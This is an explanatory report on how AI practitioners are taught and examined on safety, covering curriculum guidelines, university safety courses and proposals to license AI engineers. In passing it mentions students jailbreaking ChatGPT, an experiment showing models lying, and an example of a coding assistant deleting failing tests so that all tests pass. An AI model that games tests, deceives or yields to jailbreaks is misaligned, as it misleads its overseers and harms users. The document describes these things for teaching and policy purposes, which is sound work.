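# Teaching and examining AI practitioners on safety: whether it works and what to teach

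## What AI practitioners are taught and tested on today

AI safety education means teaching and examining people who work on AI so that the systems they build do less harm. Most of it happens in university computer science degrees, and the rest in company training and in exams from professional bodies and software vendors.

An AI practitioner is a person who trains, evaluates, secures or deploys AI systems for a living. Examples are the engineer who trains a language model, the tester who looks for dangerous behaviour before release, and the developer who connects a purchased model to a hospital's records. A doctor who asks that model a question is a user, not a practitioner. Many practitioners have computer science degrees, but others studied physics or statistics or taught themselves, so a change to the computer science syllabus reaches only some of them.

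Safety competence is the knowledge, skill and judgement to foresee, test for and reduce harm from an AI system, shown in actual work. A person can have one part of this and lack the others. The hospital's developer may know that a model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers, but be unable to build a test that avoids this. Even with such a test, she has to judge whether the error rate it measures is tolerable for questions about drug doses. A developer who has all three may still keep quiet when a manager wants to release the system before testing ends. Written examinations test knowledge most easily, but patients depend on the developer's conduct at work, which is much harder to teach or examine.

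Arguments about what to teach also depend on the terms misalignment, verifiability and transparency. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make every test pass might delete the failing tests. A claim about an AI system is verifiable if someone, whether the maker or an outsider, can check it. Transparency means that a developer discloses how it built and tested a system, what the system's limits are and what has gone wrong. A transparent company can still make claims that outsiders can't verify, for example if it publishes a long account of testing that nobody outside can repeat. An auditor may also verify a claim under a confidentiality agreement without the public learning anything.

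Four kinds of rule shape what practitioners learn. Curriculum guidelines are recommendations by professional societies on what a degree should cover, and universities may depart from them. Accreditation is outside approval of a degree programme. The accreditor does not test individual graduates, who have passed only the university's own examinations. Certification is a voluntary credential that a body awards to a person who meets its requirements, which usually include an examination. A licence is the legal permission that some professionals, such as doctors and airline pilots, need in order to practise.

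### The CS2023 guidelines

The current international guidelines for undergraduate computer science, CS2023, come from three professional societies: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ACM published the first such guidelines in 1968, and recent editions have appeared about once a decade. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj et al., 2024) divides the subject into 17 knowledge areas, including Artificial Intelligence; Security; and Society, Ethics, and the Profession. Each area is divided into units, which contain topics. Every computer science graduate must know the CS Core topics. The KA ("knowledge area") Core topics are for students who study that area in depth, and all other topics are optional.

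For each core topic, the task force also recommended one of four skill levels, which ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* defines by lists of verbs. "Explain" includes defining and describing; "apply" includes configuring, testing and debugging; "evaluate" includes comparing, criticising and choosing; and "develop" includes designing and building. Explaining is a prerequisite for the other three levels. The task force used the skill level to work out teaching time, because teaching students to do something takes longer than teaching them to describe it.

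These levels fit knowledge and skill well, but judgement only partly. The task force covers conduct separately under "professional dispositions", which it defines as values and attitudes such as being meticulous or responsible. It lists dispositions for every knowledge area but assigns them no hours of their own.

The CS Core takes 270 classroom hours. ACM assumes about 40 hours per course, so the required minimum is a little under seven courses. The table compares AI, security and ethics with the three largest areas.

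| Knowledge area | CS Core hours | Share of 270 | KA Core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and Statistical Foundations | 55 | 20.4% | 145 |
| Software Development Fundamentals | 43 | 15.9% | none |
| Algorithmic Foundations | 32 | 11.9% | 32 |
| Society, Ethics, and the Profession | 18 | 6.7% | 14 |
| Artificial Intelligence | 12 | 4.4% | 18 |
| Security | 6 | 2.2% | 35 |

Published figures for AI differ. Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* gives 16 hours, or 5.9 per cent of the core. That includes four hours that AI shares with other areas. The table counts three of these, on basic search methods, under algorithms, and one, on probability, under mathematics. Of the 16 hours, five go to search and four to machine learning, the technique behind every current language model. Three go to applications and societal impact,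 two to fundamental issues and two to ways of representing knowledge.

Even so, this is a large increase. The 2013 guidelines had two tiers of core topics, with 165 hours in the top tier and 143 in the second. Programmes had to cover all of the top tier and at least 80 per cent of the second. AI had no hours in the top tier and ten in the second. A department could skip about 28 hours of second-tier material, so it could leave out AI altogether and still comply.

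### What the required hours contain on safety

In the three hours on applications and societal impact, students must work through at least one application of AI to a real field, including its data, biases and effects on society. They also need an overview of image generators and large language models, with their uses and pitfalls, and an overview of six other topics: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human oversight and regulation, and sustainability. If half of the three hours went to those six topics, each would get fifteen minutes. Kumar and colleagues advise instructors to teach this material within the technical lessons instead of in a separate session, which may make somewhat more time for it but also makes it hard to tell how much a student received.

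Neither alignment nor AI safety is a named topic, core or optional, in the Artificial Intelligence or Security areas. Several required topics are closely related. Under machine learning, students learn about bias and "unintended consequences", and why it matters to understand what a model is doing and where it falls short. Under applications, they learn to handle underspecified problems, which are one source of misalignment. A developer who states a goal loosely may get a system that meets the stated goal but not the intended one. One suggested learning outcome is to describe how current generative models fail and how those failures could affect their use. Instructors could teach misalignment under any of these headings, but they could also cover them all without mentioning it.

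Material on checking AI systems is mostly outside the required core. All students learn to keep test data separate from training data and to estimate how a model will perform on data it has not seen. Only students who specialise in security have to study repeatable evaluation tests, verified training data and independent validation of AI systems, which are in that area's KA Core. Similarly, only those who specialise in software engineering have to study the special problems of testing safety-critical software, whose failure can injure people. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying what a program should do and checking that it does so, are entirely optional.

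Safety-critical software once had a firmer place in the curriculum. In the 2001 guidelines, *SP. Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* gives two of its 16 core hours to the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, the list of required topics that the CS2023 committee drew up at an earlier stage, includes software safety only as an example under accountability and liability. The list also requires students to learn about codes of ethics and professional certification, and to develop strategies for recognising and reporting systems or behaviour that may break the law or a professional code. A practitioner who finds a dangerous fault and faces a reluctant manager needs such strategies, though learning them in class does not ensure that the practitioner will report the fault.

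Security has six hours, the fewest of the three areas closest to safety, but this figure understates how much is taught. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the area draws on about 28 more core hours in other subjects, although eight of those cover the mathematics that cryptography relies on, not security itself. The committee first suggests spreading the six hours across existing courses, so a student can meet the requirement without taking a course in security. The outcomes it suggests for all graduates are still demanding, and include evaluating a system for possible attacks and creating a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system and how. Under the outcomes on the societal impact of AI, students formulate an AI solution, analyse its effects and describe failures, but they are not required to find or reduce a failure in a working model.

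These gaps are partly due to limits on the size of the core. Eaton and Epstein, who helped write the guidelines, report that it had to stay small enough for community colleges and small liberal arts departments, and they describe the AI hours as a minimum that larger departments should exceed. Kumar and colleagues likewise ask readers to see leaving a topic out of the CS Core as a choice of focus, "not lack of value". The AI section also received little outside review. The task force received two formal reviews of the second draft and records none of the first, although 182 educators later answered surveys about the core topics across all areas. The absence of alignment is therefore weak evidence that computer scientists considered the subject and rejected it. The text dates from 2023, and the task force expected advances in AI to make it outdated.

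### From guidelines to actual degrees

How closely universities follow the guidelines is uncertain. Eaton and Epstein write that the guidelines heavily influence degree requirements worldwide. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) looked for a university that had documented applying them as a whole and found none. Both statements can be true, since a department may use many parts of the guidelines without adopting all of them.

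Muzny and colleagues also offer the best count of what AI degrees require. They collected programme pages from 569 American institutions, which produced 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023, and found 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors by April 2026. Complete requirements were public for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors. Of those majors, 92 per cent require a general AI course and 77 per cent a machine learning course, but only 37.9 per cent require a course in AI ethics or responsible AI. Of those minors, 24.1 per cent require such an ethics or responsible AI course. Required AI courses take up between 3 and 42 credits when a bachelor's degree is scaled to 120.

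These figures probably give an upper limit on how many required courses of this kind cover safety, since a course in AI ethics may cover bias and privacy but not security testing or misalignment. The survey has no category for safety courses and does not examine course content, so it misses safety lessons within general machine learning classes. It also covers only AI degrees in one country, while most practitioners who studied computing took a general computer science degree, in which AI may still be an elective. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the educators consulted wanted a foundational AI course to become a required part of the computing curriculum, and basic AI literacy to include ethics and societal impact.

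### Accreditation, certification and licences

Accreditors also impose some requirements, though weak ones. ABET, a non-profit organisation based in the United States, accredits degree programmes in computing and engineering there and abroad. Its general criteria require every computing programme to teach the principles and practices of secure computing, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. Graduates must also be able to recognise their professional responsibilities and make informed judgements on legal and ethical grounds. ABET sets no minimum hours for these topics, so a department can cover security in a few lectures or a full course. Many computer science departments, including some of the most prestigious, lack ABET accreditation and lose little by it.

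ABET has separate, more specific criteria for cybersecurity degrees. *Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)* (Aly, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rajendra Raj, who led the Security area of CS2023, chaired the committee that developed them. The paper introduced a panel of task force members on AI, security and society. They chose these subjects because inadequacies in computer science education had put them in the news.

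The obligations mostly end at graduation. Certification examinations in AI and in security exist, but they are optional unless an employer requires them. In most countries nobody needs a licence to train, test or deploy an AI system. A hospital must check that its surgeons are licensed, but the team that builds its diagnostic software may consist of people who have never passed a safety examination of any kind, even if regulators require approval of the software itself.

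*AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration*, a paper from BCS, the United Kingdom's professional body for computing, calls for practitioners to be registered, drawing on a survey of IT professionals in the summer of 2023. Under professional registration, a body keeps a public list of people who meet its standard and can remove those who breach it. Unless the law requires registration, people not on the list can still practise, so registration alone is weaker than a licence. BCS also wants practitioners to have well-supported routes for raising the alarm when an employer asks them to act unethically or deploy AI harmfully, a proposal that depends on employers as much as on trained practitioners.

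People who think current arrangements are too weak disagree about what to do. Some say universities should teach safety within the computer science degree, so that graduates have the basics before they start work. Others say governments should license AI engineers by examination, and allow only those who pass to do the riskier kinds of work. A third group says laws, company procedures and better tools will do more for safety than any course or examination, because they change what practitioners can do and what their employers reward.

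## The case for teaching safety in computer science degrees

Supporters of teaching safety at university first argue that students can learn to test a model for harm while they learn to build one, before they have old habits to give up or a manager waiting for a release. Five years later, they may work in a team that tests only for accuracy and earns its bonus at launch, which would make a safety lesson harder to put into practice.

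Universities can also teach safety without a new law. In *Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners* (2025), Kenney and Antón describe a course on AI privacy that they proposed at Georgia Tech in August 2023 and taught the following spring. They say regulation and industry standards have lagged behind AI models, which leaves developers with more responsibility.

Students are also learning to build AI systems during the degree, so a teacher can combine safety with technical skills. If a hospital tells a developer that its model must not reveal patients' records, she needs to know how models memorise training data, how an attacker might extract that data and how much accuracy she would lose by protecting it. A machine learning class can cover all of this. In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) want even the most technical engineers to learn to turn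 ethical principles into working code.

A change to a degree takes years to have an effect, though. If a department changes its first-year teaching in 2027, the first students taught that way will finish a four-year degree in 2031. The lessons may also influence graduates less once they work for an employer that rewards something else.

### A separate safety course

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, first taught Harvard's graduate course *CS 2881R* (2025) in autumn 2025. It covered the training of language models, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), deception by models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and AI's economic and military effects. In most weeks a group of students presented an experiment. The one planned for the class on deception was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals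 lead a model to lie. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak (2025) told applicants that they would ask whether each safety method works better or worse as AI systems grow.

To apply for Harvard's first AI safety course, students had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful material in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Midway through the course, they reproduced one of five safety papers and added a variation of their own, such as trying a different model. They finished with a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. The head teaching assistant explains in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that the course used reproductions because a paper's main figure is hard to reproduce but easy to check. Coding agents have improved much since then, so a reproduced figure is now weaker evidence of a student's own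 skill, and the variation matters more.

This course comes closer than the others described here to testing safety competence, because students ran tests on real models and staff could check the results. But a student who reproduces a paper knows roughly what she should find, unlike a practitioner testing a new system before release.

Other universities set different work. Stanford (2025) teaches CS120 to undergraduates, with lectures on human preferences, adversarial attacks, interpretability, formal methods and the supervision of advanced AI. The final project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Princeton has run two seminars. Elad Hazan's COS 597Q, *AI Safety & Alignment*, ran in autumn 2023 (Hazan, *Teaching*). It combined invited talks with student presentations and included a unit on criticism of AI risk. In Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), Peter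 Henderson had students debate research papers. One student presented the paper, two attacked it and two defended it, and the audience scored it before and after the debate. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), 15-783, on jailbreaks, poisoned training data, leaks of private data and models that fail when conditions change.

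Student groups run programmes too. In MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), participants meet weekly for eight weeks to read about misalignment, threats, technical safety methods and policy.

| Course | Level | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Graduate; needs proofs, probability, machine learning and Python | Reproduce a safety paper; write a paper and present a poster |
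| Stanford, CS120 | Undergraduate; optional machine learning recap | Weekly quizzes; final project (a third of the grade); two peer reviews (a twelfth) |
| Princeton, COS 597Q | Graduate and undergraduate; needs a machine learning course | Present selected readings |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Advanced seminar | Debates (35%), participation (15%), project (50%) |
| CMU, 15-783 | Graduate | Assignments and projects |
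| MIT AI Alignment | Introductory | Read and discuss; no work outside meetings |

Few people can teach such courses. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, lectured in the Princeton, Harvard and Stanford courses in 2025, and Barak was also a guest at Princeton. The head teaching assistant at Harvard thinks that a similar course could do well without famous speakers, but stresses how much time the staff spent on Harvard's and doubts that it would have gone as well with undergraduates. When Harvard (2025) surveyed the 65 students, those who replied rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall, well above the department's average of 3.99. They rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below average. Other universities can use recordings of a good lecturer, but someone still has to read each student's project and find the mistakes in it.

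Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. Barak offered about $50 per group for the first project and $500 for the final one, and most students used much less.

The shortage of teachers also makes universities depend on AI companies. Eight of the ten guest lecturers Harvard names are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Barak disclosed his own conflict of interest in the syllabus, and in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) he admits that he finds OpenAI speakers easier to get and knows OpenAI's methods better. One student complained in the Harvard survey that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel", and that recording the classes for YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Companies also supply tools. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines gave students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) access to its model-training service.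 The course states that sponsorship does not influence content or grading.

These ties are useful because company researchers see firsthand how the largest models are built, and most professors do not. Students who are told about the ties know there may be bias, but they still have to spot it themselves. Henderson's debates are a simple remedy, because two students have to look for weaknesses in each paper, whoever wrote it.

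An optional course may also miss the people who need it most. At Harvard, 274 people filled in the interest form, and staff then selected partly on interest and background. One student who appears in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, already helped to run the university's AI safety group. This self-selection is probably stronger in voluntary student programmes. Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2025), for example, states the goal of preparing participants to start a career in AI safety. Still, not everyone in the Harvard class was an enthusiast. Of the students surveyed, 14 gave a degree requirement as a reason for enrolling and 22 said they took it as an elective. One who was not very worried about AI risk praised the course but kept the same research interests.

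### Modules inside existing courses

The alternative to a separate course is to add a few hours of safety to courses that students already take. This reaches people who would never choose the subject, and it takes less room in a crowded timetable. A separate course often takes up more than its own hours because students need other courses first. UMass' *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* assumes earlier classes in language processing, machine learning and security, so a student has to fit in four courses to take it.

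Safety modules in other courses depend on many instructors, and each can leave the subject to someone else. Before designing their course, Kenney and Antón asked 11 Georgia Tech professors who taught AI or related subjects how they covered privacy. Only one course gave it real attention, in a single lecture. After teaching their own 16-week course, Kenney and Antón divided its content into seven modules for other classes. For instance, data science students would learn to assess a project's privacy risks, and finance students would study bias in lending decisions. Kenney and Antón have not yet reported whether the modules work. Their full course had problems with fast-changing material, too little computing power and students with very different preparation. Modules would not remove the first two problems.

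Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) teaches safety as part of an engineering course, *Machine Learning in Production* (2023). The course follows a product from first model to maintenance and covers safety, security, fairness and explainability along the way. CMU now expects to run it every spring and autumn, and shares the slides and assignments under an open licence, which helps departments that have no specialist.

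A general requirement can bring in many students. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI course at the University of Texas at Austin that has no prerequisites and meets a university-wide ethics requirement. Only seven students withdrew and 206 finished. One of its 14 weeks covered alignment and existential threats, and the assignments involved almost no programming. The course works as general education, but most future practitioners would need more.

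It is hard to say how many departments require safety teaching in either form, because Muzny and colleagues did not count it separately. Weichert and colleagues report, based on their own earlier review, that computer science students usually have to take only a general computing ethics course, if their university offers one.

Weichert and colleagues also provide the best measurements of a module. They taught it at Virginia Tech in a course that meets the graduate ethics requirement, so the students came from across the department. Three 75-minute lectures covered technology and power, algorithmic bias, and AI regulation. Groups of two or three then had to jailbreak a model or adjust one to follow an ethical principle. All 18 groups chose the jailbreak, and 14 of them attacked ChatGPT. Most tried to get offensive language or advice on illegal acts, and not all succeeded. Each group also had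 to propose a way to prevent the harm, but many did little more than state that the model should not give such answers. The instructors graded the work only on completion.

Forty-four students answered a survey before the module and 30 answered one after it. Both surveys included the same 14 statements about attitudes, and average agreement rose significantly on these six:

| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
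|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 |
| Government regulates AI adequately | 2.41 | 2.67 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect users | 3.82 | 4.23 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect society | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| I will follow news about AI regulation | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| I can discuss AI regulation with friends or peers | 3.50 | 3.80 |

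The results are a little odd, since students became more satisfied with current regulation and also wanted more protection. The table leaves out the two statements closest to safety competence, which were about students' confidence in applying ethical principles and implementing AI policies in their own work. Responses to these two statements did not change significantly.

Even the six changes are uncertain. Weichert and colleagues compared the later answers with the earlier average as if that average were exact, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. They also did not match each student's two answers, so the averages may have moved partly because fewer students replied the second time. They conclude that such a small intervention does not easily alter students' basic attitudes.

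Teaching a safety module in a technical class does not by itself connect safety to technical work. Weichert and colleagues tried an earlier version of their module in a machine learning course and judged that it failed to connect with the technical content, so they added the jailbreak assignment.

None of these teachers taught the same material both ways and compared the results, so the choice between designs rests mostly on argument. A few hours are enough to explain misalignment and let students watch a model fail, but not enough for them to practise designing tests and learn from the tests that miss problems. Departments that can afford both should probably require everyone to take a module and offer a full course to students who expect to test or secure models. If a department can afford only one, there is a stronger case for the compulsory module, because it also reaches students who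 would otherwise avoid the subject.

### What student surveys can show

Tan and colleagues designed a course for a university with limited resources. In what they call an illustrative review of Japanese courses, they found plenty on ethics and AI literacy but much less practice in testing systems. They taught the course in 2024 as a graduate elective at a private science and engineering university in Japan, and opened it to exchange students, including undergraduates. Thirty-five students attended a three-and-a-half-hour session each week for seven weeks.

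The course began with machine learning and simple generative models, then moved to alignment, evaluation and governance. Guest speakers explained how to build a transformer, the design behind current language models. They also discussed the safety of AI agents and corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it. Students worked in seven groups. They had varied backgrounds, so Tan and colleagues left out coding labs and focused on recognising failures, planning tests and arguing for remedies.

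Attendance counted for 20 per cent of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30 per cent, and a final presentation and report for 50 per cent. For the midterm, each group chose a failure, such as a model's confident but false answers, and outlined how to test for it and reduce it. In a final report of more than two pages, the groups set out a research plan covering the risks, the people affected, the proposed tests, the criteria for success and the reasons for the remedy.

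The students therefore planned tests but did not have to run any. A plan can look sound and still miss the fault it was meant to catch, and students usually discover this only by trying it out. At Swarthmore, a small liberal arts college, students on an AI security course in autumn 2026 had labs on poisoning training data and on working out whether a model had been trained on a particular record. Several of the Japanese students asked for similar labs, or at least short demonstrations.

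At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire. Eleven said they had "sufficiently achieved" the goal on reasoning about ethics and safety, five said "somewhat", one was neutral and two said "not at all". The results for machine learning fundamentals were similar, with 13 answering "sufficiently achieved" and three "somewhat". Sixteen were satisfied with the course. One group later turned its project into a workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

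Tan and colleagues conclude that the design worked for most students. Most of those who replied to the survey liked the course and felt they had learned from it, but their answers can't show that they became competent. There was no test at the start, so a student who could already reason well about AI failures counts as a success for the course. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from what students learned over the same seven weeks in other classes, from the news or by using AI tools.

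Self-assessment is also a problem because a student needs much of the skill she is judging to tell whether she reasons well about safety. If she has never seen her own test miss a fault, she has little reason to doubt it. Because 16 students did not answer, the true share could be anywhere from 46 per cent, if none of them had achieved the goal even somewhat, to 91 per cent, if all of them had.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply and that the survey can't show what caused any gains. They plan to add tests before and after the course and to mark projects against set criteria. A stronger study would also give students an unfamiliar system with known faults and have markers score the students' findings without knowing who had taken the course.

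Popular courses could provide the comparison group with little extra work. Barak's course at Harvard received 274 expressions of interest and had about 65 students. If he had chosen students at random from the applicants who passed the entry homework, he could have compared them with equally keen and able applicants who did not get a place.

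## The case for licensing AI engineers by examination

A university can require its own students to study safety, but it cannot control who builds AI systems. Supporters of licensing want the law to bar untrained people from the work, including those who never earned a degree.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest proposal for licensing AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Her opening example is the software developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 and predict its course. One review she cites covered 731 systems and found five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another covered 62 and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using such tools on patients. Sharma blames poor data and basic mistakes in training and testing. An examiner can fairly easily test whether engineers know about such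 mistakes, so the COVID tools are good evidence for some minimum standard. They are weaker evidence for an examination, because some teams built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks and may have known how to avoid these mistakes but been in a hurry.

### How the licence would work

Sharma reports that very few AI degree programmes require courses in safety, security or ethics, and she would start by making such courses compulsory. A later count by Muzny and colleagues is slightly more encouraging, at least on ethics.

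Congress would then create a federal licensing board. American states usually license professions, but Sharma prefers a national body because AI products cross state lines. The board would include members of the public, and she suggests that half its members be people who do not practise AI engineering. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, described a body composed of AI engineers.

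The board would first decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks the term must include training a model, but leaves open whether it includes compiling the training data or testing the result. She wants the board, not Congress, to write the definition so that it can change as the work does. In medicine, for example, nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do. Whether the definition includes testing matters a great deal for safety, because if it doesn't, the people who look for dangerous behaviour before release will need no licence.

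Next, the board and professional associations would write binding standards for technical work as well as ethics. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft standards and taking public comments. A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who broke a standard, and the board would investigate. Penalties would range from censure, fines and compulsory training to suspension or loss of the licence. People harmed by an engineer's work could also sue for malpractice.

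Sharma also wants one person to be responsible for a team's mistakes. In 1981 a walkway in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer who had verbally approved an unsafe design change argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible in the same way, for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. That person would have a strong reason to ask questions. But the answers would be harder to get than for a walkway, whose load an engineer can recalculate, because nobody can check everything a large model might do.

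The plan is vaguest about the examination. Sharma wants applicants to demonstrate competence, but in 2023 she left it to the board to decide whether they should sit an examination, hold a particular degree or have several years of experience. A compulsory degree would exclude self-taught engineers, even those who could pass an examination open to everyone.

### Research and open-source work

Sharma would require a licence only for commercial work. Licences have traditionally applied to people who offer the public an expert service, and a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. She argues that people who explore new techniques in research labs or open-source communities are likewise not practising AI engineering. She accepts that their work may need some other kind of regulation.

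The exemption has clear benefits. Without it, the Harvard students who reproduced emergent misalignment for homework might have needed a licence. But it works best when harm begins with a product's release, and a research model can cause harm earlier. A model that can write and run code and access the internet could attack an outside computer before anyone has decided to sell it.

American lawmakers have considered such cases. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the U.S. House in July, covers incidents in which a frontier model (one of the most capable) contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incidents it lists include a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, either of which could happen in a laboratory.

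Research is also hard to separate from product development inside a company. An engineer may train a model for months before managers decide whether to release it. If she counts as a researcher until then, she can do the riskiest work without a licence. The board could narrow this gap by requiring a licence for work on any model with dangerous abilities or access to outside systems, whether or not it is for sale. It could also ask for risky experiments to be approved in advance, as ethics committees approve medical research on people.

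Open-source work raises a similar problem. Sharma imagines that the profession might forbid engineers to open-source highly capable models, in which case Meta could not make its employees do so. But an unlicensed volunteer could still publish one, and other people could then copy it and remove its safeguards without selling anything.

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, proposed a different rule in the Law Gazette in late 2023. Britain would regulate anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business", meaning for pay. The rule would cover a salaried researcher, even at a non-profit, but not an unpaid open-source contributor. They took the idea from financial services, where the regulator looks at what people do rather than their job titles or degrees. Their rule would leave fewer researchers unregulated than Sharma's, but it would also cover many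 whose models could hardly hurt anyone.

### Refusing an employer's order

Sharma argues mainly that a licence would let an engineer refuse an order. Suppose a manager wants to release the hospital's system before testing ends. A developer who objects today may have little beyond her own judgement to rely on. Under a binding standard, she could reply that an early release would be malpractice and that she could lose her licence for it. Sharma compares her to a doctor whose hospital wants him to see twice as many patients a day, and who can refuse if that would mean giving them substandard care.

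The employer would also have reasons to back down. If it forced an engineer to break a standard, it could be liable too. Sharma expects companies to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers another reason to be careful. An engineer who resigned would keep her licence and could show it to investors or a new employer.

The argument is strongest when the standard is specific. A rule that developers must test a medical model on records from the hospital that will use it gives the engineer a clear requirement to cite. If the rule requires only adequate testing, the manager can say that the testing was adequate. Even with a specific rule, if another licensed engineer will sign, or the manager can give the job to people the legal definition doesn't cover, her refusal only delays the release. A licence also does not by itself stop the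 company from dismissing her, so she would still need the kind of support for raising the alarm that BCS recommends.

Accounting shows that licensing does not guarantee sound work. Sharma mentions Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a case in which accountants' mistakes harmed society. Enron's auditors approved its accounts even though they belonged to a licensed profession with binding standards.

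### Oaths and the licensing of models

Some writers propose an oath, which needs no new law. In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Nikolaos Siafakas drafted one for students to take at graduation or when they receive a licence. They would swear to make AI beneficial and safe, use it to improve space travel, share their knowledge and declare conflicts of interest. They would also promise to prevent professional misconduct "even if my life is in danger", and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons.

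Siafakas, a professor of medicine at the University of Crete, hopes that an oath would protect scientists from malicious employers and that those who broke it could lose the right to work in AI. But without a licensing law, there is no such right to take away. His draft would also give the hospital's developer little help, because she would swear to make AI safe without being told how much testing is enough. Siafakas admits that the medical oath did not prevent Nazi doctors' atrocities or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. He also wants ethics committees, regulators and an international treaty.

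In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) asked researchers and technology professionals about such an oath, and they disagreed. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, favoured one partly because AI practitioners may never meet the people their work affects most. John Nosta, an adviser to Google Health, thought it was more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution. Neither side offered evidence that an oath changes what people do. Sharma borrows the name of the Hippocratic oath, but her plan relies on standards and penalties.

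In 2026, American debate about licensing turned to AI models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June the Trump administration placed de facto limits on Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. In August the administration reportedly completed an unpublished framework for frontier developers, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls voluntary "in name only". California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws.

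A government that controls releases can stop a dangerous model no matter who built it, and does not have to decide who counts as an engineer. Sharma objects that licences for companies or models favour large firms and keep skilled people working for them, while a personal licence helps engineers leave and compete. A country could use both kinds of licence. Turner and Goodman point out that financial regulators already oversee individuals as well as the firms that employ them.

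### The precedent in software engineering

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The state's engineering board expected licensing to improve both the education of software professionals and their work, according to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Kennedy and Vardi, 2002). Kennedy and Vardi were sceptical, as was much of the computing profession.

ACM (2002) explains that its council opposed licensing software engineers in May 1999 because it thought the step premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the council withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society that it considered too closely tied to licensing. Part of its objection was specific to American law, under which a software engineer could get a licence only as a Professional Engineer, by passing a test on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.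 A new board for AI could avoid this requirement. It would be harder to avoid ACM's other objection, that the public would take a licence as assurance that the holder could build reliable software, and ACM thought the field knew too little to give that assurance.

An ACM task force on safety-critical software, led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, also rejected licensing. Knight and Leveson (2002) point out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company from licensing, and that companies employed almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. They also expected the examination to be out of date most of the time, because examiners typically took three years to update one. They thought even a current examination would do little for safety, because it would test only minimal competence. They preferred a mix of government oversight,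 product inspection, better education and legal remedies.

David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed engineer in Canada, argued for licensing. He believed that many software failures happened because programmers neglected simple, accepted design principles, and that some had never heard of them. A regulator could require programmers to learn these principles. But he was unhappy with the results in Ontario, which had licensed about 300 software specialists. Most had trained in related fields such as electrical engineering, and he thought many lacked essential computer science knowledge. He blamed both the engineering regulators and the computer scientists, who had fought over whether to license instead of working out what to require.

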